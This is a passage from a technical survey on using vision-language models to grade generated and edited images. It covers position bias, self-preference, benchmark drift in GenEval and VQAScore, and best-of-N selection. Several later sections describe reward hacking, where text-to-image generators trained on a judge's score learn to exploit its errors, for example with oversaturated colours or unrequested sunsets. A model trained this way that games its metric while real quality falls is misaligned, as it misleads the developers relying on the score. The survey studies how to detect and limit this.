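When the graders no longer had anything to check an answer against, Gemini 3 Pro deducted an average of 91% of the possible points, but GPT-5.1 deducted only 19%. With a 19% deduction, an answer that first scored 9 would still get about 7.5. Reasoning before scoring seems to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite deducted 39% with reasoning and 11% without it.

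Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, removed the image from the graders' input. On one set of paired answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. GPT-4o and the other graders tended to choose the more detailed answer, even when they could answer the question correctly themselves, so poor image perception was not the main cause of this preference.

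These results do not measure how lenient the same models are towards generated images. A grader can accept a written answer that sounds right while ignoring the picture, but when it grades a generated image, the picture is what it has to judge. It might still take a similar shortcut and score the image as if it contained everything the prompt mentions. SIA has the grader describe the result before considering the requested changes, which is a sensible precaution against this.

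### Do graders favour their own developer's images?

If GPT-5 compares an image by OpenAI with one by Google, it might favour OpenAI's. The obvious test is to see which image it prefers, but OpenAI's may simply be better. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, worked around this problem for image captions:

1. Twelve models each write a caption for 4,500 photographs.
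2. Every model scores all the captions, including its own, which gives an average score for each combination of writer and grader.
3. The researchers rescale each grader's averages to the same mean and spread, so that strict and generous graders become comparable.
4. They then rescale the scores each writer received to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive number now means that a grader was kinder to that writer than the other graders were.

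All twelve models had positive scores for favouring their own captions. When the graders could also see captions written by people, these scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.64. Related models also tended to favour one another. Among the four models based on Qwen, nine of the twelve scores for favouring another member of the group were positive.

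These numbers measure how much a grader stands out from the others, and with twelve graders they cannot exceed √11, or about 3.3. InternVL's 3.02 is close to that limit, but the number of points it adds could still be small.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes self-preference in grading written text as real but small, varied, and largely due to style. In one study it cites, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the effect by a third to a half. In another, eight of 20 graders favoured their own answers when the answers were of equal quality, and nine favoured the other model's.

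No comparable study of generated images seems to exist, so whether graders favour their own developer's generators is unknown. The caption results are only a weak guide, because one proposed cause of self-preference is that a model assigns high probability to its own wording, and a grader that takes images only as input assigns no such probability to a picture. Shared training data could still create a preference. The twelve-by-twelve design would work for images if enough developers offered both a grader and a generator. Until someone runs that study, comparing verdicts from two developers' graders would show whether each ranks its own company's generator higher than the other grader does.

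### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. Huang and colleagues measured what this does on their pairs of edits:

| Grader | Pairs decided, one order | Accuracy | Pairs decided, both orders | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
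| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o with VIEScore | 94.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.1% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

The rule raises accuracy for four of the graders by discarding doubtful pairs, without correcting any verdicts. The remaining pairs are probably easier, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence of how well the graders judge close calls. Qwen3.5-Plus loses two thirds of its pairs and is wrong more often on the rest, so a grader can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong.

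Someone who only wants to rank generators can keep the conflicting pairs and count each as half a win for each side, which removes the advantage of position. Suppose generator A's image is better in 65% of pairs, and the grader chooses by position in 40% of pairs and correctly in the rest. A's apparent win rate is then 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.59, so its lead shrinks but it still ranks first. Showing each pair once in random order gives the same result on average with half the calls, but with more noise.

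### Written rubrics

Rubrics reduce position bias mainly when they draw on human preferences. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, rubrics that models wrote without human preferences to guide them shrank the gap between the two presentation orders by only 2 to 4 points. Adding examples of human preferences and the reasons for them cut the gap from more than 30 points to between 8.9 and 10.3, and raised average accuracy to 85% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The examples came from the training portion of the same dataset as the test, so part of the accuracy gain may come from learning preferences specific to that dataset.

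A rubric does not prevent every bias. All five graders in EditJudgeBias scored separate criteria, and the invented praise still raised every score. Hwang and colleagues tried several prompt changes to prevent inflated scores, and some helped, but none eliminated the inflation.

### Panels of graders

A panel combines the scores of several models. Like extra human raters, it reduces only the errors that its members don't share.

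Huang and colleagues put the five graders' scores on a common scale and took the median. Naming the editing model or adding a caption no longer had a measurable effect, because these cues had moved individual graders in different directions. The sticker still lowered the median by 0.45 standard deviations, the band of text lowered it by 0.28, and the invented praise raised it by 0.16.

A panel of graders can reduce self-preference because each model favours different captions. Koyama and colleagues combined five models, with weights fitted to human ratings. InternVL's score for its own captions, measured without human captions for reference, fell from 3.03 to 0.34 when the panel judged them, and GPT-4o's fell from 1.08 to 0.23. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the panel agreed slightly better with people on one set of captions (a Kendall correlation of 0.564 against 0.561) and slightly worse on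 another (0.590 against 0.615). A panel of only Qwen models would probably help less, because related models share preferences. Five graders also cost several times as much to run as one.

Developers can remedy some biases more easily by hiding the cue from the grader. They can withhold the generator's name, earlier scores and other graders' opinions, none of which the grader needs, and leave out boxes and captions that they added themselves. They can't remove writing or stray objects that the generator put in the picture, because the grader has to judge those too.

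A laboratory can also run a small test for position bias on its own grader. The grader judges 200 pairs, judges them again in the same order, and then judges them with the images swapped, for a total of 600 calls. The laboratory then compares how often the grader changes its choice of image in the repeat run and in the swapped run. The difference between the two rates shows how much of the instability comes from the order.

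## When generators improve or are tuned to a judge's score

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy and biases on one set of images, and the results may not hold for others. As new generators make images unlike those originally tested, the judge's scores can gradually diverge from people's, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. Developers can also use a judge to select images or train a generator, which makes the images the judge overrates more common.

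### How GenEval checks an image

GenEval, the alignment test from 2023, has 553 short prompts made from templates. They cover single objects, pairs of objects, counts from two to four, colours, positions, and colours assigned to two different objects. The scoring goes like this:

1. An object detector finds the objects in the image and outlines them. It learned to do this from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.
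2. The program checks that the requested objects are there, in the right number.
3. For colours, it cuts out each object, hides the background and uses CLIP to identify the colour.
4. For positions, it compares the coordinates of the boxes around the two objects. The boxes may overlap only up to a set limit.

Some correct images fail these checks. If a suitcase is under a table, their boxes overlap heavily, so the program will probably mark the position as wrong. CLIP can also get the colour of an object with holes wrong, because part of the background shows through. Still, GenEval matched people's judgement on 83% of images when it was released.

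### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues tested whether this was still true for eight generators released over about three years. Three people judged whether each image matched the prompt, and the majority decided. Six of the generators also produced a second set of images from longer, rewritten prompts, which brought the total to 23,226 human judgements. The table shows the results for the original prompts, with a calculation in the last column that is explained below.

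| Generator | GenEval | People | A judge with fixed 83% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 45% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 68% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 65% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 78% |

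GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points below them for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues attribute the larger gap to changes in the generated images, which GenEval's old detector and CLIP can no longer assess reliably.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of the gap, though. Suppose a judge passes 83% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones, and these rates never change. If people consider a share h of a generator's images correct, the judge reports

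0.83h + 0.17(1 − h) = 0.17 + 0.66h.

The two kinds of error nearly cancel for a weak generator, but the judge scores a strong one too low. A strong generator produces few incorrect images that the judge could pass by mistake, while the judge still fails 17% of the correct ones. The scores this judge would report, shown in the last column of the table, are all within four points of GenEval's actual scores. GenEval may therefore have made many of these errors from the start, without much effect on its averages. Measuring its agreement with people on single images from each generator would show how much it got worse.

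GenEval still ranked the eight generators fairly well, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.90 calculated from the table. But people ranked Gemini first, while GenEval ranked it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Mistakes near the top matter more because that is where developers compare their newest models.

GenEval ranked the generators much less accurately on prompts that had been rewritten to add detail, a step many current generators use before producing an image. Across the six generators tested this way, ρ was only 0.09. People scored the four best generators between 94.8% and 96.7%, too close to rank with 553 images each. GenEval put Qwen-Image 7.6 points ahead of FLUX.1-dev, while people put FLUX.1-dev half a point ahead.

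The test was therefore saturated, meaning that the best generators made almost no errors on it. This had been true for more than a year, since FLUX.1-dev came out in August 2024. GenEval's scores did not reflect the saturation. Gemini scored 82.1% with rewritten prompts, so GenEval failed 17.9% of its images, while people failed only 3.3%. At least four in five of the images GenEval failed must have been correct.

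### VQAScore and newer generators

GenEval 2, the replacement test, has 800 harder prompts with three to ten elements each. These leave room for scores to rise again, but the judge can still go out of date. Kamath and colleagues tested this for VQAScore with three base models: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). With each one, VQAScore agreed well with people on generators older than the base model, and progressively less on newer ones.

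AUROC, the measure of agreement used here, does not depend on the share of correct images, so the arithmetic that may explain GenEval's gap does not apply. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, but that alone should make agreement start to fall at the same generator for every base model, not after each model's own release.

Soft-TIFA, which uses a separate question for each element, lost less agreement. A narrow question, such as whether the pigs are pink, may be easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of image. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer time, and the newest base model had been out for only three months when they published.

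Preference-trained scorers probably go out of date too. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* suggests that this may partly explain the low accuracy of older scorers, some of which learned from images of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. This is weaker evidence than the VQAScore test, because the older scorers also use older base models, which could also lower their accuracy. Switching to a newer judge helps whether the cause is the training images or the base model.

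### Selection, training and the judge's errors

In best-of-N selection, a generator makes N images for a prompt and a judge picks one, which leaves the generator unchanged. In training, the developer uses the judge's scores to change the generator so that it makes high-scoring images more often.

Both methods favour images that the judge overrates. Suppose the score is s = q + e, where q is the real quality and e is the judge's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The highest-scoring of eight images will then score, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations of q above the mean, and half of that will be error. The selected image is still better on average than one picked at random, but the score exaggerates the improvement by a factor of two.

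Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one image in 100 has garish colours, and the judge wrongly gives these images very high scores. The chance that a set contains at least one of them is 8% for eight images and 63% for 100. Training can have a much larger effect. If garish images keep getting the highest scores, the generator learns to make them more often, until most of its output is garish. It may also start making kinds of images that it almost never made before and that nobody has tested the judge on.

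### Choosing the best of several images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* tested whether graders that agree more with people also pick better images. Two generators, one strong and one weaker, made eight candidates per prompt, and seven graders each picked a winner through a knockout tournament. When GPT-5 did the picking, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%. Across graders, accuracy on the human-labelled pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* correlated with the score of the selected images at more than 0.8.

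This suggests that agreement on pairs is a useful guide to how well a grader selects images. However, each test's usual metric scored those it selected, and people did not rate them again. If GPT-5 and that metric overrate the same images, some of the six-point gain is not real.

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) compared selections with human ratings that the grader never saw. It used 300 prompts from *CulturalFrames*, a set about customs in ten countries, with three or four existing images per prompt. The last column below shows how much of the possible improvement over random choice each method achieved, based on average ratings.

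| Method of choosing | Average human rating, 0 to 1 | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.730 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.770 | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, majority over three orders | 0.795 | 33% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.799 | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.827 | 49% |
| Always the best-rated image | 0.929 | 100% |

The 4-billion-parameter grader did worse than CLIP, mostly because of position bias. It picked the first image in 49% of calls, compared with the 28% expected from a grader with no position preference. Reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of prompts. The 8-billion-parameter grader picked the first image in 27% of calls and did better than CLIP.

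CLIP did better here than on the difficult pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, where CLIPScore was no better than chance. The candidates here came from four different generators, and many lacked something the prompt had asked for. A coarse check can often detect such omissions.

A filter that works for one grader needs to be tested again when the grader changes. The usual remedy for position bias is to keep only the choices that stay the same in every order. This worked well for the 4B grader, whose choices rated 0.141 above random on the 40% of prompts that passed the filter and 0.030 below random on the rest. For the 8B grader, the same filter mainly discarded good choices, since the rejected ones were still 0.068 above random. Seo also tried keeping only the choices on which the 4B grader agreed with a weaker model, but those were worse than random, probably because both models preferred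 the first positions.

### A higher score that people did not notice

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a program that turns the prompt into a list of requirements and checks every image against it with object detectors and other tools. If an image fails a requirement, the program edits that image or makes a new one, up to a limit of 32 images.

On GenEval 2, this raised the Soft-TIFA score for whole prompts from 34.2% to 71.5%. Picking the best of 32 images with a vision-language model reached only 41.6%. On DrawBench, the set of deliberately difficult prompts, EPIC raised VQAScore from 0.856 for a single image to 0.896.

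People did not clearly prefer EPIC's images. In a blinded study on DrawBench, three raters compared each of 800 pairs, with each pair containing an image from EPIC and an image from one of four alternatives. They preferred EPIC's image 46.7–54.1% of the time for alignment and 46.9–52.0% for visual quality, depending on the alternative, and no result differed significantly from an even split. With about 200 pairs per alternative, the study could have missed an advantage of a few percentage points.

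The human study used other prompts, so it doesn't show that the large gain on GenEval 2 is false. Another AI model judged EPIC's list of requirements complete for 98% of the prompts in GenEval 2 but only 74% of those in DrawBench. EPIC's gains may be real for prompts that consist of objects, numbers and positions, and much smaller for the rest. On DrawBench, the rise in VQAScore was not a reliable sign that people would like the images more.

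### Training a generator on a score

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in a generator's scores while people judge its images to be worse. *StyleGAN-NADA* describes an early example, a failed attempt to train a generator on CLIP similarity alone.

Many recent studies use a method called GRPO. The generator makes a group of images for the same prompt, and a judge scores them. The program then calculates an advantage for each image,

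A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes images with a positive advantage more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn trivial differences into strong training signals. Scores of 0.301, 0.300 and 0.299 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, namely about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. In the first group, the differences may be nothing but noise.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) identifies this as a cause of reward hacking. In its experiments, a generator trained on HPSv2 kept scoring higher, but its image quality began to collapse around step 160, with extremely saturated colours. With UnifiedReward, whose scores differ more within a group, the problem appeared later.

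Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked other scores during training. Training on HPSv2 raised that score and a separate beauty score but made the images match their prompts less well. Training on an object detector, or on a multimodal model fine-tuned to check alignment, made the images match their prompts better but lowered scores for beauty and quality. The scenes also became simpler, with the requested objects in the centre. PickScore and VQAScore did not improve steadily with any of the rewards.

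Distorted objects appeared with every reward, including duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it can still detect a badly drawn object, such as a tennis racket. These scores therefore provide little training signal against such defects.

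Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the trained generators on WISE. These scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. The combination with ArtifactReward, a defect scorer, is described below.

| Reward used in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
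| Alignment grader | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

HPSv2 made the images prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, every reward improved all three grades. The same reward can therefore help a weak generator but harm a stronger one, perhaps because a weak generator has more obvious faults to fix. GPT-4o is not a strong judge of WISE prompts, so small differences in the table mean little. However, the drop in realism with HPSv2 fits the oversaturated images that both research teams describe.

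Rewards that measure something objective can also cause problems. *GARDO* (2025) reports that training a generator on how well software can read the text in its images improved the lettering but reduced image quality.

### How a critic's habits spread

A generator can also lose variety while its score improves. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of training that uses written corrections instead of scores. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the generator draws three. A multimodal model, called the critic, writes a more detailed prompt, and the generator learns to draw from the original prompt what it would have drawn from the new one. But the critic usually adds other details too, and may put the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. In these experiments, it added an unrequested setting or lighting to 59–74% of its rewrites.

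To measure the effect, the researchers told the critic to mention warm sunset light in every rewrite. Before training, 1.4–2.7% of the images from three generators showed a sunset. After training with two existing methods, between 82.1% and 99.6% did. One of these methods still raised Qwen-Image's Soft-TIFA score from 31.8 to 37.6, so anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the generator had improved. The sunsets didn't count against it because questions about monkeys or their number don't test for them.

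The researchers' method, Hindsight Twins, uses the critic's rewrite twice, once with the correct detail and once with the mistake. In the monkey example, the two versions differ only in "four" and "three". The generator learns from the difference between its responses to them, so the log and the sunset, which appear in both, largely cancel out. Sunsets stayed at 1.2–2.4%, and Qwen-Image's score rose to 49.3.

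### EditScore in training

Training on a judge's score can also work well. *EditScore* fine-tunes a family of Qwen models to score edited images, using scores and explanations from GPT-4.1. The researchers used these scorers to train OmniGen2, an open image editor, and compared the results with those from training on other rewards. The grades come from GEdit-Bench and run from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Consistency | Perceptual quality | Overall |
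|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, not fine-tuned | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 |
| EditScore, 7 billion parameters | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 |
| EditScore, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 |

The ordinary 7B model worked poorly as a reward, making edits follow instructions slightly better but look worse. A fine-tuned model of the same size improved both qualities and did better than an ordinary model ten times as large. Training averaged four EditScore ratings for each edit because a single rating was sometimes unstable.

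GPT-4.1 is the usual grader for GEdit-Bench, and it also supplied the labels for EditScore, so some of the gain could come from learning GPT-4.1's preferences. Results on another set of edits make this less of a worry. The first EditScore model raised the DINO score there from 0.822 to 0.870 and CLIP-I from 0.876 to 0.900. An editor that simply changed images less would also gain on these measures, but its results should match the requested description less well, and CLIP's image-text similarity barely changed (0.310 against 0.309). These are all automated scores, so they don't show how much people would prefer the new edits.

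The judge that agrees with people most often may not be the best one for training. GPT-5 agreed with people on 75.5% of the study's pairs and GPT-4.1 on 70.5%. Yet an editor trained with a scorer based on GPT-4.1's labels did slightly better than one trained with a scorer based on GPT-5's, even when GPT-5 graded the results (5.83 against 5.77). The researchers attribute this to GPT-4.1's wider spread of scores, which they say gives training a clearer signal.

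A developer can also use a judge to choose training examples without rewarding the generator directly. Wu and colleagues used EditReward to select the best 20,000 examples from a larger collection of edits. An editing model trained on this selection scored 7.1 on GEdit-Bench, compared with 6.7 for one trained on the whole collection. The judge's errors still affect which examples are kept, but the generator can't exploit them by producing new images.

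### Limiting how far training goes

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. This avoids the collapse but, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out, does not remove its cause. There is also no standard stopping point. Quality collapsed at around step 160 in *Pref-GRPO* with HPSv2 as the reward, while Hong and colleagues saw their measures begin to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

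Regularisation keeps the trained generator close to the original. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL(trained generator, original generator),

where KL is a measure of how differently the two generators behave, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *EditScore* used a β of 0.04. A strong penalty prevents extreme changes, but it also blocks useful ones, because the original generator has faults too. *GARDO* reports that this can slow learning, and adds a bonus for variety to encourage new kinds of good images.

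Training a generator to win image comparisons may be safer than training it to maximise a score. *Pref-GRPO* rewards each image for how often it wins against others in its group, and long training did not lead to the same visible decline. Training became more stable even when the wins came from ordinary scores, so the change of goal seems to matter more than the choice of judge.

Combining several rewards helps with a fault only if one of them penalises it. In Hong and colleagues' study, HPSv2 and the object detector partly made up for each other's weaknesses, but the images still had distorted objects. The team therefore added ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic defects, and tuned the question's wording on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of their pairs, and adding it to HPSv2 raised the larger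 generator's realism from 0.475 to 0.661. Beauty fell from 0.653 to 0.582, probably because the colours became less intense.

### Judges kept out of training

A second judge that is not used in training can help check a generator tuned to the first judge's score, because the generator has no direct way to learn the second judge's errors. If the training score rises but the second judge's score does not, the generator may be exploiting the first judge's errors. The two judges should come from different model families.

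In the experiments with Hindsight Twins, the critic was Qwen3-VL-32B and the main score came from the related Qwen3-VL-8B, so Li and colleagues added InternVL3.5-38B as an independent judge. On prompts left out of training, Qwen-Image's main score rose from 33.9 to 45.3, and its InternVL score rose from 50.4 to 59.2. Its score on GenEval, which uses an older object detector, also rose, from 73.9 to 77.3. Since these judges work differently, the improvement in prompt alignment is probably real.

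An independent judge will still miss problems that its question doesn't cover. InternVL helped reveal the spread of sunsets because the researchers asked it specifically about sunsets. If they had asked only whether each image matched its prompt, InternVL would probably have missed the problem, as Soft-TIFA did. A second judge also stops being independent if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose which version of a generator to keep, because that is another form of best-of-N selection.

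### Fresh human checks

People can notice faults that nobody thought to ask about, and a laboratory could use them to test for drift with fewer than 23,000 judgements. It could take 200 images from a new generator, have people mark each one as right or wrong, and compare the result with the judge's score for the same images. If the judge wrongly fails 20% of the images and wrongly passes 2%, its score will be about 18 points lower than the human score, give or take six. A sample of this size would reveal GenEval's error on Gemini, but not its three-point error on SDXL.

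People should compare images from a generator trained on a score with images from the version before training, using prompts that include ordinary requests not used in the training. Raters should also see several images from each version together, because a single picture of monkeys at sunset looks fine even if the generator gives almost every picture the same light.
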